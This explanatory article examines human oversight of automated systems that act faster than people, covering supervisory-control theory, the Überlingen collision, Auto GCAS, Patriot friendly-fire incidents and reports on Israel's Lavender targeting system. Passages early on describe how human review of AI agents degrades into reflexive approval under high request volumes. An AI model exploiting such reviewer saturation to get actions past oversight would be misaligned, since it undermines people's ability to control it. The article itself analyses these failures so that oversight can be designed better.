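# Human oversight and agency in systems where AI acts faster than people

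## The roles people play and the limits of time and attention

Human oversight of an automated system means directing it, checking it, correcting it and answering for what it does. Human agency is people's capacity to shape what happens through their own decisions. Both are harder to maintain when a machine acts faster than a person can respond, or makes more decisions than a person can read. Pilots face this problem when a collision-avoidance computer gives them seconds to climb or descend. It also affects missile crews, stock traders, drivers of partly automated cars, patients with implants that stimulate the brain, and programmers who work with AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks). The European Union's AI Act includes a duty of human oversight.

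Engineers and psychologists worked on the subject decades before today's AI systems existed. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### What people do around an automated system

A person's role in an automated system depends mainly on when they decide and what happens if they do nothing. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action, so work stops if that person is distracted. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, but the work continues unchecked if that person is distracted.

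People can also set limits in advance within which the system acts without human approval. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of an engine's fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers constrain it in the design. In Manheim and Homewood's view, such limits are enough on their own only where designers can describe all the relevant situations. If the surroundings change, or the range of possible actions is open, the limits may not cover what the system does.

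Other people serve as a fallback, taking over when the automation fails or reaches the limit of what it can handle. Still others step in afterward to read the logs, hear an appeal or reverse the result. Banks catch some fraudulent payments as they happen and reverse others later.

These roles carry different decision rights, meaning recognised authority to make, veto or reverse a given decision. A person in the loop makes the final decision on each action, and a person on the loop can veto actions. A later reviewer may have the right to reverse an action, but this is useful only if the action can be undone. Many systems combine roles. For instance, a hospital infusion pump works within set ranges of dose and flow rate while staff monitor it.

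A person can have recognised authority over a system but no real influence on it in practice. Manheim and Homewood describe arrangements in which a person's only job is to approve a result the computer has already determined. The approval step makes the process look supervised, but the system is not designed to respond to the approver's judgement.

### Levels and functions of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles that carry sensors and mechanical arms. Murky water and delayed signals made these vehicles hard to steer by hand, so it made sense to have a computer do short stretches of the work. With one MIT system of the period, an operator could record the moves for unscrewing a nut, have the arm repeat them at the press of a button,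 and take back control by pulling the stick.

Their scale has ten levels. At level one, the person makes every decision. Over levels two to four, the computer lists options, then recommends one, then selects one that the person may or may not carry out. At level five, the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, which corresponds to a human in the loop. At level six, it announces its choice in time for the person to stop it, which corresponds to a human on the loop. From level seven up, the computer acts first and reports afterwards, if at all. At level ten, it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

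A single level of automation for a whole system leaves out a good deal, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In a car with satellite navigation and cruise control, for example, the navigation unit gathers position and traffic data and works out journey times without help, then offers a few routes and leaves the choice and the steering to the driver. With cruise control, the driver decides on a speed and the machine operates the throttle.

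The separation matters for oversight because a person can make the decisions while depending entirely on a machine for the other functions. Someone who chooses between options but knows the situation only through the machine's sensors and analysis is less independent than the word "decision" suggests.

Neither scheme reliably predicts how people will behave. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In an exchange with David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may fail to describe operators in complex systems, where the outcome probably depends on more than how people process information. The levels and functions are useful for describing who does what, but designers cannot determine from them which arrangement will be safe.

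### Control and oversight

Policy documents often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, and Manheim and Homewood argue that this confusion makes it hard to judge whether a system is supervised at all. They define control as operational measures, applied before or during the system's action, that are meant to prevent failures. Examples are hard limits in the software, approval steps and shutdown switches. Oversight is either part of management and policy or takes place after the event. It works largely by detecting failures, repairing harm and giving people reasons to avoid further failures, through means such as liability rules, accident reports and appeals.

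Oversight and control overlap when someone watches a system in real time. Watching is a form of oversight, but the person also needs a means of control, such as a stop button, to prevent anything.

Whether an act is oversight or control depends partly on what one counts as the system. Manheim and Homewood imagine an automated production line whose output passes a human inspector. Rejecting a bad part is oversight if the inspector is outside the system and control if the inspector is part of it. In their view, management should decide which applies and document the decision. Either way, even a thorough audit cannot prevent harm that occurs before the audit.

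### The time limit and the volume limit

Speed determines whether a person can exercise control in real time. A person can prevent a harm only if

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm occurs.*

To intervene in time, a person must be able to understand what is happening and react before the harm occurs. Manheim and Homewood call a violation of this limit a speed mismatch, and list it among the main ways supervision fails.

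Suppose a fault will burst a pressure vessel in 60 seconds. The operator takes 5 seconds to notice the alarm, 40 to work out which valve has stuck, 5 to decide what to do and 15 to close the valve. That takes 65 seconds, so the vessel bursts even though nobody was careless. A better alarm could save at most 5 seconds, but a display that identified the valve might save 30.

Limits set in advance avoid this inequality because people do the understanding and deciding earlier, but then no person decides the particular case. Reversing the action afterwards also avoids it, if the harm is easy to undo. Extra time does not always help. Manheim and Homewood give the example of AI systems that change the code of complex software, where even the developers often do not understand what a change will do, so watching the changes as they happen achieves little.

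A person may also have ample time for each decision and simply face too many of them. Review is real only if

*number of decisions × time each one needs ≤ the reviewers' total working time.*

A hypothetical company runs 50 AI agents, and each sends 20 permission prompts an hour, which are requests for a person to approve one action. At 30 seconds each, every hour's 1,000 prompts would take about 8.3 hours to review, so nine people working without a break could just keep up. One person working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each prompt, or could spend 30 seconds on each and cover only six agents. If software passed on only the riskiest 5 per cent, one person could review those 50 prompts in 25 minutes. But no one would review the other 950, and their outcomes would depend on the software and whoever set its threshold.

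Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the last prompt of the day gets the same care as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary software guards that refer an agent's actions to a human reviewer. One refers five actions, and the reviewer reads each carefully. The other refers hundreds, and by the three-hundredth harmless one the reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit, so a malicious action among them gets through. The paper concludes that the safest referral rate is below 100%. Its example is illustrative, and the best rate will depend on how fast real reviewers tire and how well the software identifies dangerous actions.

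Hiring more reviewers may not be enough to keep up with the volume of submissions. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) considers settings in which review capacity grows slowly while a large, open group of people can easily submit more AI-generated material. Once the volume stays above capacity, review in these settings becomes a formality. Delegating the judgement to another AI system reduces the reviewers' workload, but the paper argues that it also brings back the risk of fabricated output that the review was meant to contain.

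### Bainbridge's argument

In both inequalities, the person's abilities are fixed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation changes those abilities, often for the worse. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Her argument starts with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to replace the operator with automation. Designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble. They also leave the operator with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator has to check that the automatic system works properly and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it does not.

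Taking over from an automated system requires more than average skill, because something has usually gone wrong by then. But an operator who has only been watching has had little practice, and skills fade without it. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm can't do this and must act on minimal information. Automation therefore increases the time an operator needs to understand the situation when the least time is available.

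Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the source, and someone has to notice when the alarm itself is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

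Bainbridge called the task of monitoring a computer's decisions impossible. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it more quickly than a human operator, taking more factors into account and applying more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the operator has no sound basis for judging that either.

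In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argued that if people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Some failures leave an operator several minutes to work out what is happening and shut the process down. For somewhat faster failures, thoroughly practised responses can give the operator more time. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

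*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's experiments and some observation, and some of its evidence goes against its conclusion. In one study it cites, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. In another, pilots planned more under autopilot during aircraft emergencies, though less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions. Automation can evidently free attention as well as dull it, depending on how busy the person is. The description "impossible task" also fits checking a computer's steps better than checking its results. A driver cannot retrace a route calculation but can see that the road ends at a river. The paper's conclusion is strongest where a bad result is as hard to recognise as a bad step.

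Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the drop in performance when a person must take over from automation after a period without active control, having lost track of the situation, let their attention lapse or fallen out of practice. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, warns that reducing users' active involvement may lengthen their response times in emergencies.

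Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It can affect even someone who approves every action, so being in the loop does not protect against it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how automation bias combines with fatigue from repeated requests until approval becomes a reflex, which it calls oversight saturation. This condition can persist unnoticed long before any failure gets through, so a record without failures is weak evidence that anyone is still reading the requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the person in the loop must be able to see independently what is happening in it, a requirement that more staff or time would not meet.

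A title such as "supervisor" or "safety driver" does little to establish a person's role in a fast system. For each system, one has to find out how much time people had to respond, who had the final say, and who was accountable for the result.

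## Aircraft collision avoidance: when the machine's instruction takes priority

Airliners carry a computer that tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend when a collision may be less than a minute away. Pilots call it TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), though international rules use the name ACAS. It works independently of air traffic controllers, who normally keep aircraft apart. Work on such a system began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The United States made TCAS compulsory for larger airliners from the end of 1993, and European states followed in 2000.

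### How TCAS works

Aircraft carry transponders, radio devices that reply to signals from ground radar. TCAS sends out similar signals and uses the replies to work out the distance, direction and height of other aircraft. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains in its booklet on the system that the alerts depend mainly on time:

*time to closest approach = distance between the aircraft ÷ speed at which they are closing.*

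Two aircraft 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots will meet in 36 seconds. At a tenth of that closing speed, they would take six minutes.

TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, a recorded voice calling "traffic, traffic". Pilots should then look for the other aircraft and prepare, but not manoeuvre. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows, such as "climb, climb", and the pilot has five seconds to begin the manoeuvre. At cruising height the thresholds are 48 seconds for the first advisory and 35 for the second. When both aircraft have the full system, their computers coordinate by radio link, so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

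In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, TCAS automates every function except the action, which the pilot performs by hand after switching off the autopilot. The aircraft does not respond unless the pilot acts, but the pilot's task is to carry out the machine's decision, not to approve it.

TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it depends on the other aircraft reporting its height accurately and not manoeuvring against the advisory. Safety studies that the FAA describes found that TCAS would prevent more than nine in ten near mid-air collisions but would also cause a few new ones.

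### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles near the German town of Überlingen, in airspace controlled from Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructs what happened from flight recorders, radio and radar recordings, and a memory chip in the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

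In Zurich one controller was handling all the traffic while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the computers, so his radar screen did not show visual warnings of conflicts. They had also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. A controller in Karlsruhe received an automatic warning of the conflict at 21:33:24 but could not get through. Meanwhile the Zurich controller was moving between two screens and two radio frequencies to deal with a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen. He had until 21:33:49 to tell the Tupolev to descend if the aircraft were to stay properly separated, but he gave the instruction a minute later.

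| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both cockpits. |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. The instructor in command orders the descent before the message ends. |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the control column forward. At the same moment TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
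| 21:34:58 | 34 | The Boeing's captain, alone at the controls, switches off the autopilot and starts down. |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says, "It says climb." The instructor answers, "He is guiding us down." |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his instruction. He then gives the wrong position for the other aircraft, to the right instead of the left. |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster, and its captain complies. |
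| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller, busy with the Airbus, does not hear it. |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster. The copilot again points out the instruction. |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people. |

Either instruction would probably have prevented the collision on its own. The BFU concluded that the controller's order, although late, would have worked if TCAS had not also instructed the Boeing to descend. It also assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

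The controller could not see that the two instructions conflicted. TCAS did not transmit its advisories to the ground, and his radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, so he could not have seen the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the impact. By then he had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus.

The Tupolev's crew had noticed the other aircraft more than two minutes before the collision. When TCAS instructed them to climb, they apparently did not take into account that the other crew had very likely just received the opposite instruction. Crews need to know this before they fly, because 36 seconds is too little time to learn it. The Tupolev's pilots had taken a TCAS course but had never practised in a simulator, and according to their airline they had never received a real advisory. The copilot, who seems to have understood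 best, had no assigned duty on the flight and was sitting behind the commander.

TCAS could reverse its advisories if a crew flew against them. The version on board did so only if the aircraft that would now be told to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other, and these two aircraft stayed at almost the same height as they descended. Engineers later changed the software to allow more reversals when two aircraft climb or descend together.

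### Conflicting instructions, before and after

The rules in 2002 did not clearly settle what a pilot should do when TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict, while a technical annex warned them against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller had priority. The Tupolev's own manual described the controller's instructions as a main means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional one, but also prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. European guidance said plainly that the pilot should follow TCAS in such a case, but it bound neither airline.

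Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller said, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO changed its procedures in late 2003. Pilots must now follow the advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory.

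There are good technical reasons to follow the machine rather than the controller. TCAS recalculates every second and coordinates both aircraft, while the controller's picture may be several seconds old. The rule also has to be the same for everyone, because an advisory to climb depends on the other crew obeying its advisory to descend.

Crews do not always follow the written rule. Near Bern in June 2011, two aircraft passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. Swiss investigators found that one crew had followed TCAS at first, then gone back to the controller's instructions.

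Responsibility follows the same priority. Under US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". The FAA manual for pilots, as reproduced in Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded*, relieves controllers of responsibility for standard separation after a TCAS manoeuvre. Their responsibility resumes once the aircraft is back at its assigned height and course, the controller has issued other instructions, or the crew has reported the manoeuvre complete. Neither provision settles who is responsible if a crew obeys an advisory and the aircraft still collides.

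### Who was held to account

The BFU's legal purpose was to prevent further accidents, and its report disclaims any aim of assigning blame. The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew flew against the advisory. It gave equal space to the systemic causes, which were the contradictory rules and night staffing at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company. News outlets divided the blame differently. Swissinfo's headline, *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*, emphasised the individuals. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* described Skyguide as the most widely criticised party and reported that it accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

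The pilots had died in the collision. In February 2004 Vitaly Kaloyev, whose wife and two children had died on the Tupolev, killed the controller, Peter Nielsen, at his home near Zurich. A Swiss court convicted Kaloyev the following year.

In September 2007 a district court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide. It gave three suspended prison sentences, fined the fourth, and acquitted four other employees. In a civil case in 2006, a court in Konstanz held the German state liable to the Tupolev's operator because Germany had left control of its airspace to a foreign company without a proper legal basis.

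The criminal court thus focused on people who had months or years to act, rather than on the controller at the radar screen. Managers could have stopped the single-controller night shift at any time, so lack of time did not excuse them. Responsibility for the contradictory rules is harder to assign because ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines had each written part of them.

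### Automatic ground collision avoidance

TCAS depends on a pilot who is able and willing to respond. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, are concentrating on a target, or have blacked out in a hard turn and cannot respond to a warning. Engineers at Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force therefore developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which flies the escape manoeuvre itself. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014 and later extended it to the F-35.

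The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. The system does nothing as long as the path clears the ground by a set margin. When that margin is about to disappear, the computer flies the manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is climbing clear.

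The designers followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that interrupted them. Civil aviation had already faced the same problem. The FAA and the airlines rejected collision avoidance designs of the late 1960s and early 1970s because frequent unnecessary alarms would have undermined crews' trust.

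To avoid impeding the pilot, Auto GCAS does not take over until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. By then, recovery is possible for only another second or two, roughly, which is too little time for a person to respond to a warning. The pilot can still cancel the automatic manoeuvre with a paddle switch on the control stick.

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn, and his aircraft went into a steep dive. His instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly told him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness and flew home. By the early 2020s, the military and the manufacturer credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

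That figure comes from the organisations that built and use the system, and counting each save requires a judgement about what would have happened without it. The judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a dive, but harder when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later without help. Still, even a few clear cases are strong evidence for a device that hardly ever intervenes, provided it does not cause accidents itself.

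### What happens to the pilot's authority

One objection is that both systems take away a person's right to decide exactly when it matters most. Before ICAO changed its rules, a captain could weigh TCAS's instruction against the controller's. Now the captain must follow TCAS, and the FAA's own safety studies imply that on rare occasions doing so will create the danger. The exception for unsafe manoeuvres helps only if the pilot can tell that the manoeuvre is unsafe. At Überlingen, neither crew could judge the other aircraft's path by eye in the dark until it was too late. The BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle make the final decision, but found that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

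For TCAS, the objection overstates how much authority the pilot had before. A controller's instructions were already binding in normal flight, and the Tupolev's captain was choosing between two outside instructions with little knowledge of his own. The new rule took authority mainly from the controller. The pilot still flies the aircraft and can refuse an advisory, but is then responsible for the result.

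Defenders of these systems reply that pilots and regulators chose the arrangement beforehand, when they had time to think. For TCAS, the record partly supports them. During trials in the 1980s, Piedmont Airlines flew about 900 hours with the displays hidden from its pilots, then about 1,200 hours with pilots able to see the displays and free to act on them. Pilots and observers filled in questionnaires after each advisory, and the results changed the software, the displays and the training. The FAA kept revising the system. After pilots misread the instruction "adjust vertical speed" and sometimes manoeuvred the wrong way, engineers replaced it with "level off".

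But the pilots over Überlingen had not taken part in those trials. Russia did not require TCAS for domestic flights, and the Tupolev carried it because large airliners could not enter European airspace without it. Other people had decided that TCAS should take priority, and the crew's manual obscured that decision. Agreement in advance can justify overruling someone later only if that person knows the terms, and in 2002 the responsible institutions had not made them clear.

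Auto GCAS takes more authority from the pilot because it moves the controls itself, but it does so for a much shorter time. An unconscious pilot cannot fly the aircraft anyway, and surviving allows them to take control again. The harder case is a disoriented pilot who is convinced that the aircraft is the right way up. That pilot may mistake the rescue for a malfunction and override it with the paddle switch, which could be fatal. The designers kept the switch anyway, so the pilot has final authority even when they may be wrong.

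## Missile defence and target selection: approving force in seconds

Armed forces use computers to help decide what to destroy, and a mistake can kill people who had no part in the decision. A missile-defence crew may have a minute or less to act. Officers planning air strikes usually have longer for each decision, but a computer may propose more targets than they can properly check.

### The Patriot's two modes

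The Patriot is an air defence system that the US Army first fielded in 1984. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its computer classifies them, and a crew in a control station can fire interceptor missiles at those that appear hostile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account of the system by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot and similar systems.

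In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. The operator can also abort a missile the system has already fired. The operator has the same information in both modes, and in both the computer has classified an object as a missile or an aircraft before anyone considers firing at it.

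Engineers adapted the firing logic of the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error. The Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where objects are easier to confuse. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the mode.

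In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too quickly for an operator to take part in each step of an interception, so crews switched the Patriot to automatic. Critics later disputed how many Scuds it had hit, but the Army was pleased with it and, in Hawley's account, became complacent. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the likely consequences, but he says it had no effect.

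### The Tornado, March 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly towards it. The battery queried the aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment, which should have answered with a coded signal, but received no reply. The crew fired and hit the Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator.

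The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If it had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, with little on false alarms or the weapons Iraq was known to have.

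The crew also had few ways to check the computer's output. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning. The crew had no independent picture of the airspace, which might have shown a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

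Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the battery. The board found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence, but that those rules were too weak to protect friendly aircraft. It also criticised the criteria the computer used to identify an anti-radiation missile. Programmers had set them long before the minute the crew had to decide, and had made them broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its airfield met them.

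The board's public summary does not make clear which mode the battery was using. It describes the crew launching the missile, whereas Hawley attributes both 2003 shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic operation.

### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any further launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but ordered them to put their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

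On 2 April, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion, ordered the launchers brought to ready. By Hawley's account, the director meant only that the crews should prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The system engaged as soon as a launcher was ready. There was no ballistic missile, but the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004), died instantly.

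The new procedure put a human decision before the launch, but the person who made it did not realise it was a decision to fire. In theory, the standby arrangement gave the tactical director a veto, but the wording of the order obscured how to use it. An approval step offers little protection if the machine responds to the approval in a way the approver does not expect.

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission, so the decision effectively removed the Patriot from the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, which he attributes to luck. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

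### Trust, training and the odds of error

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, succeeding against eight and probably against the ninth, and those missiles caused no coalition deaths or damage. Hawley counts 11 engagements in total, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft.

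Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate produces a large share of false targets. If the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would generate about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its proposed targets would be friendly aircraft. In a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft flying, the same error rate would produce only a small share of false targets.

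The Board found that the Patriot's largely automatic protocol, displays and software would have suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. It recommended giving operators more control over major actions and changing the software, displays and training to support this. It also found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and wondered why nobody had fixed it. The full report is classified, and the Board acknowledged that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

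Giving operators more control helps only if they are able to use it. The Army general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and he came to doubt that any training would make people reliable supervisors of one. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the computer's classifications and included incidents like the two shootdowns in their training. But it did not lengthen the training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. Similar errors continued in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

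Hawley had warned the Army beforehand, so he had some reason to want the failures to confirm his view. But the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that training that encouraged trust in the system was part of the problem.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted. In his view, the board was judging with hindsight, and both crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

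### What +972 reported about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such tools.

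According to these sources, analysts gave Lavender data on known militants, and the software learned to recognise features those militants shared, such as patterns of communication. It then gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people. One officer said they lowered the threshold on days with too few targets because superiors demanded more.

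About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The military then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. One officer, identified in the article as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day, adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Separate software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home, and the air force then bombed the home.

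Checking for a male voice could not detect the errors the sources described. They said the system had marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. They also said that in the first weeks the military permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

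If the 10 per cent error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them would have had no affiliation with Hamas's military wing. This is not an estimate of how many were killed by mistake, because the military did not strike everyone on the list. The error rate would also have changed with the threshold and with how broadly officers defined a militant. For example, a sample of 300 would estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points for the lists it came from, but would provide little information about later lists made with a lower threshold.

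The volume limit from the first section gives another way to examine the claim. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours. At half an hour each, they take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working eight-hour days could finish in a little over three weeks. By B.'s own figures, checking 60 targets a day at 20 seconds each would take him only 20 minutes. He no doubt had other work, but the sources do not describe a deadline like the Patriot crew's one minute. A militant might leave the house before a strike, but officers could have checked who he was days earlier. If the account is accurate, the review was short because of a decision about how much checking a junior target deserved.

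One source defended that decision, saying that in war there was no time to investigate every junior suspect, so officers accepted a margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Several sources said the military had since stopped mass strikes on junior militants in their homes, partly because of American pressure and a wish to save munitions.

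### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. +972 shared its findings with the Guardian before publication (Fortune, 2024), and the IDF sent the newspaper a detailed reply. The IDF said that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that the IDF uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It also denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

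The IDF (2024) published a longer statement in June of that year, last updated on 19 October 2026, that sets out the procedure. A trained analyst must identify each target by independently examining the intelligence, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. A different person, the operational commander, then decides whether to strike after considering military, legal and humanitarian advice. The commander must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike. A person's appearance in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for treating them as a target. On this account, the software reduces errors by bringing relevant information to the analyst's attention, and several people have the authority to make decisions before a strike.

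Parts of both accounts could be true, because the IDF mainly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they say happened in a few chaotic weeks. But +972's sources also say that Lavender scores people on how likely they are to be militants, which directly contradicts the IDF's statement that it does not use AI to make such predictions. +972 also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer described software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. The footage supports the claim that such a tool exists, although the article does not report that he named Lavender. He also insisted that people made the final decisions.

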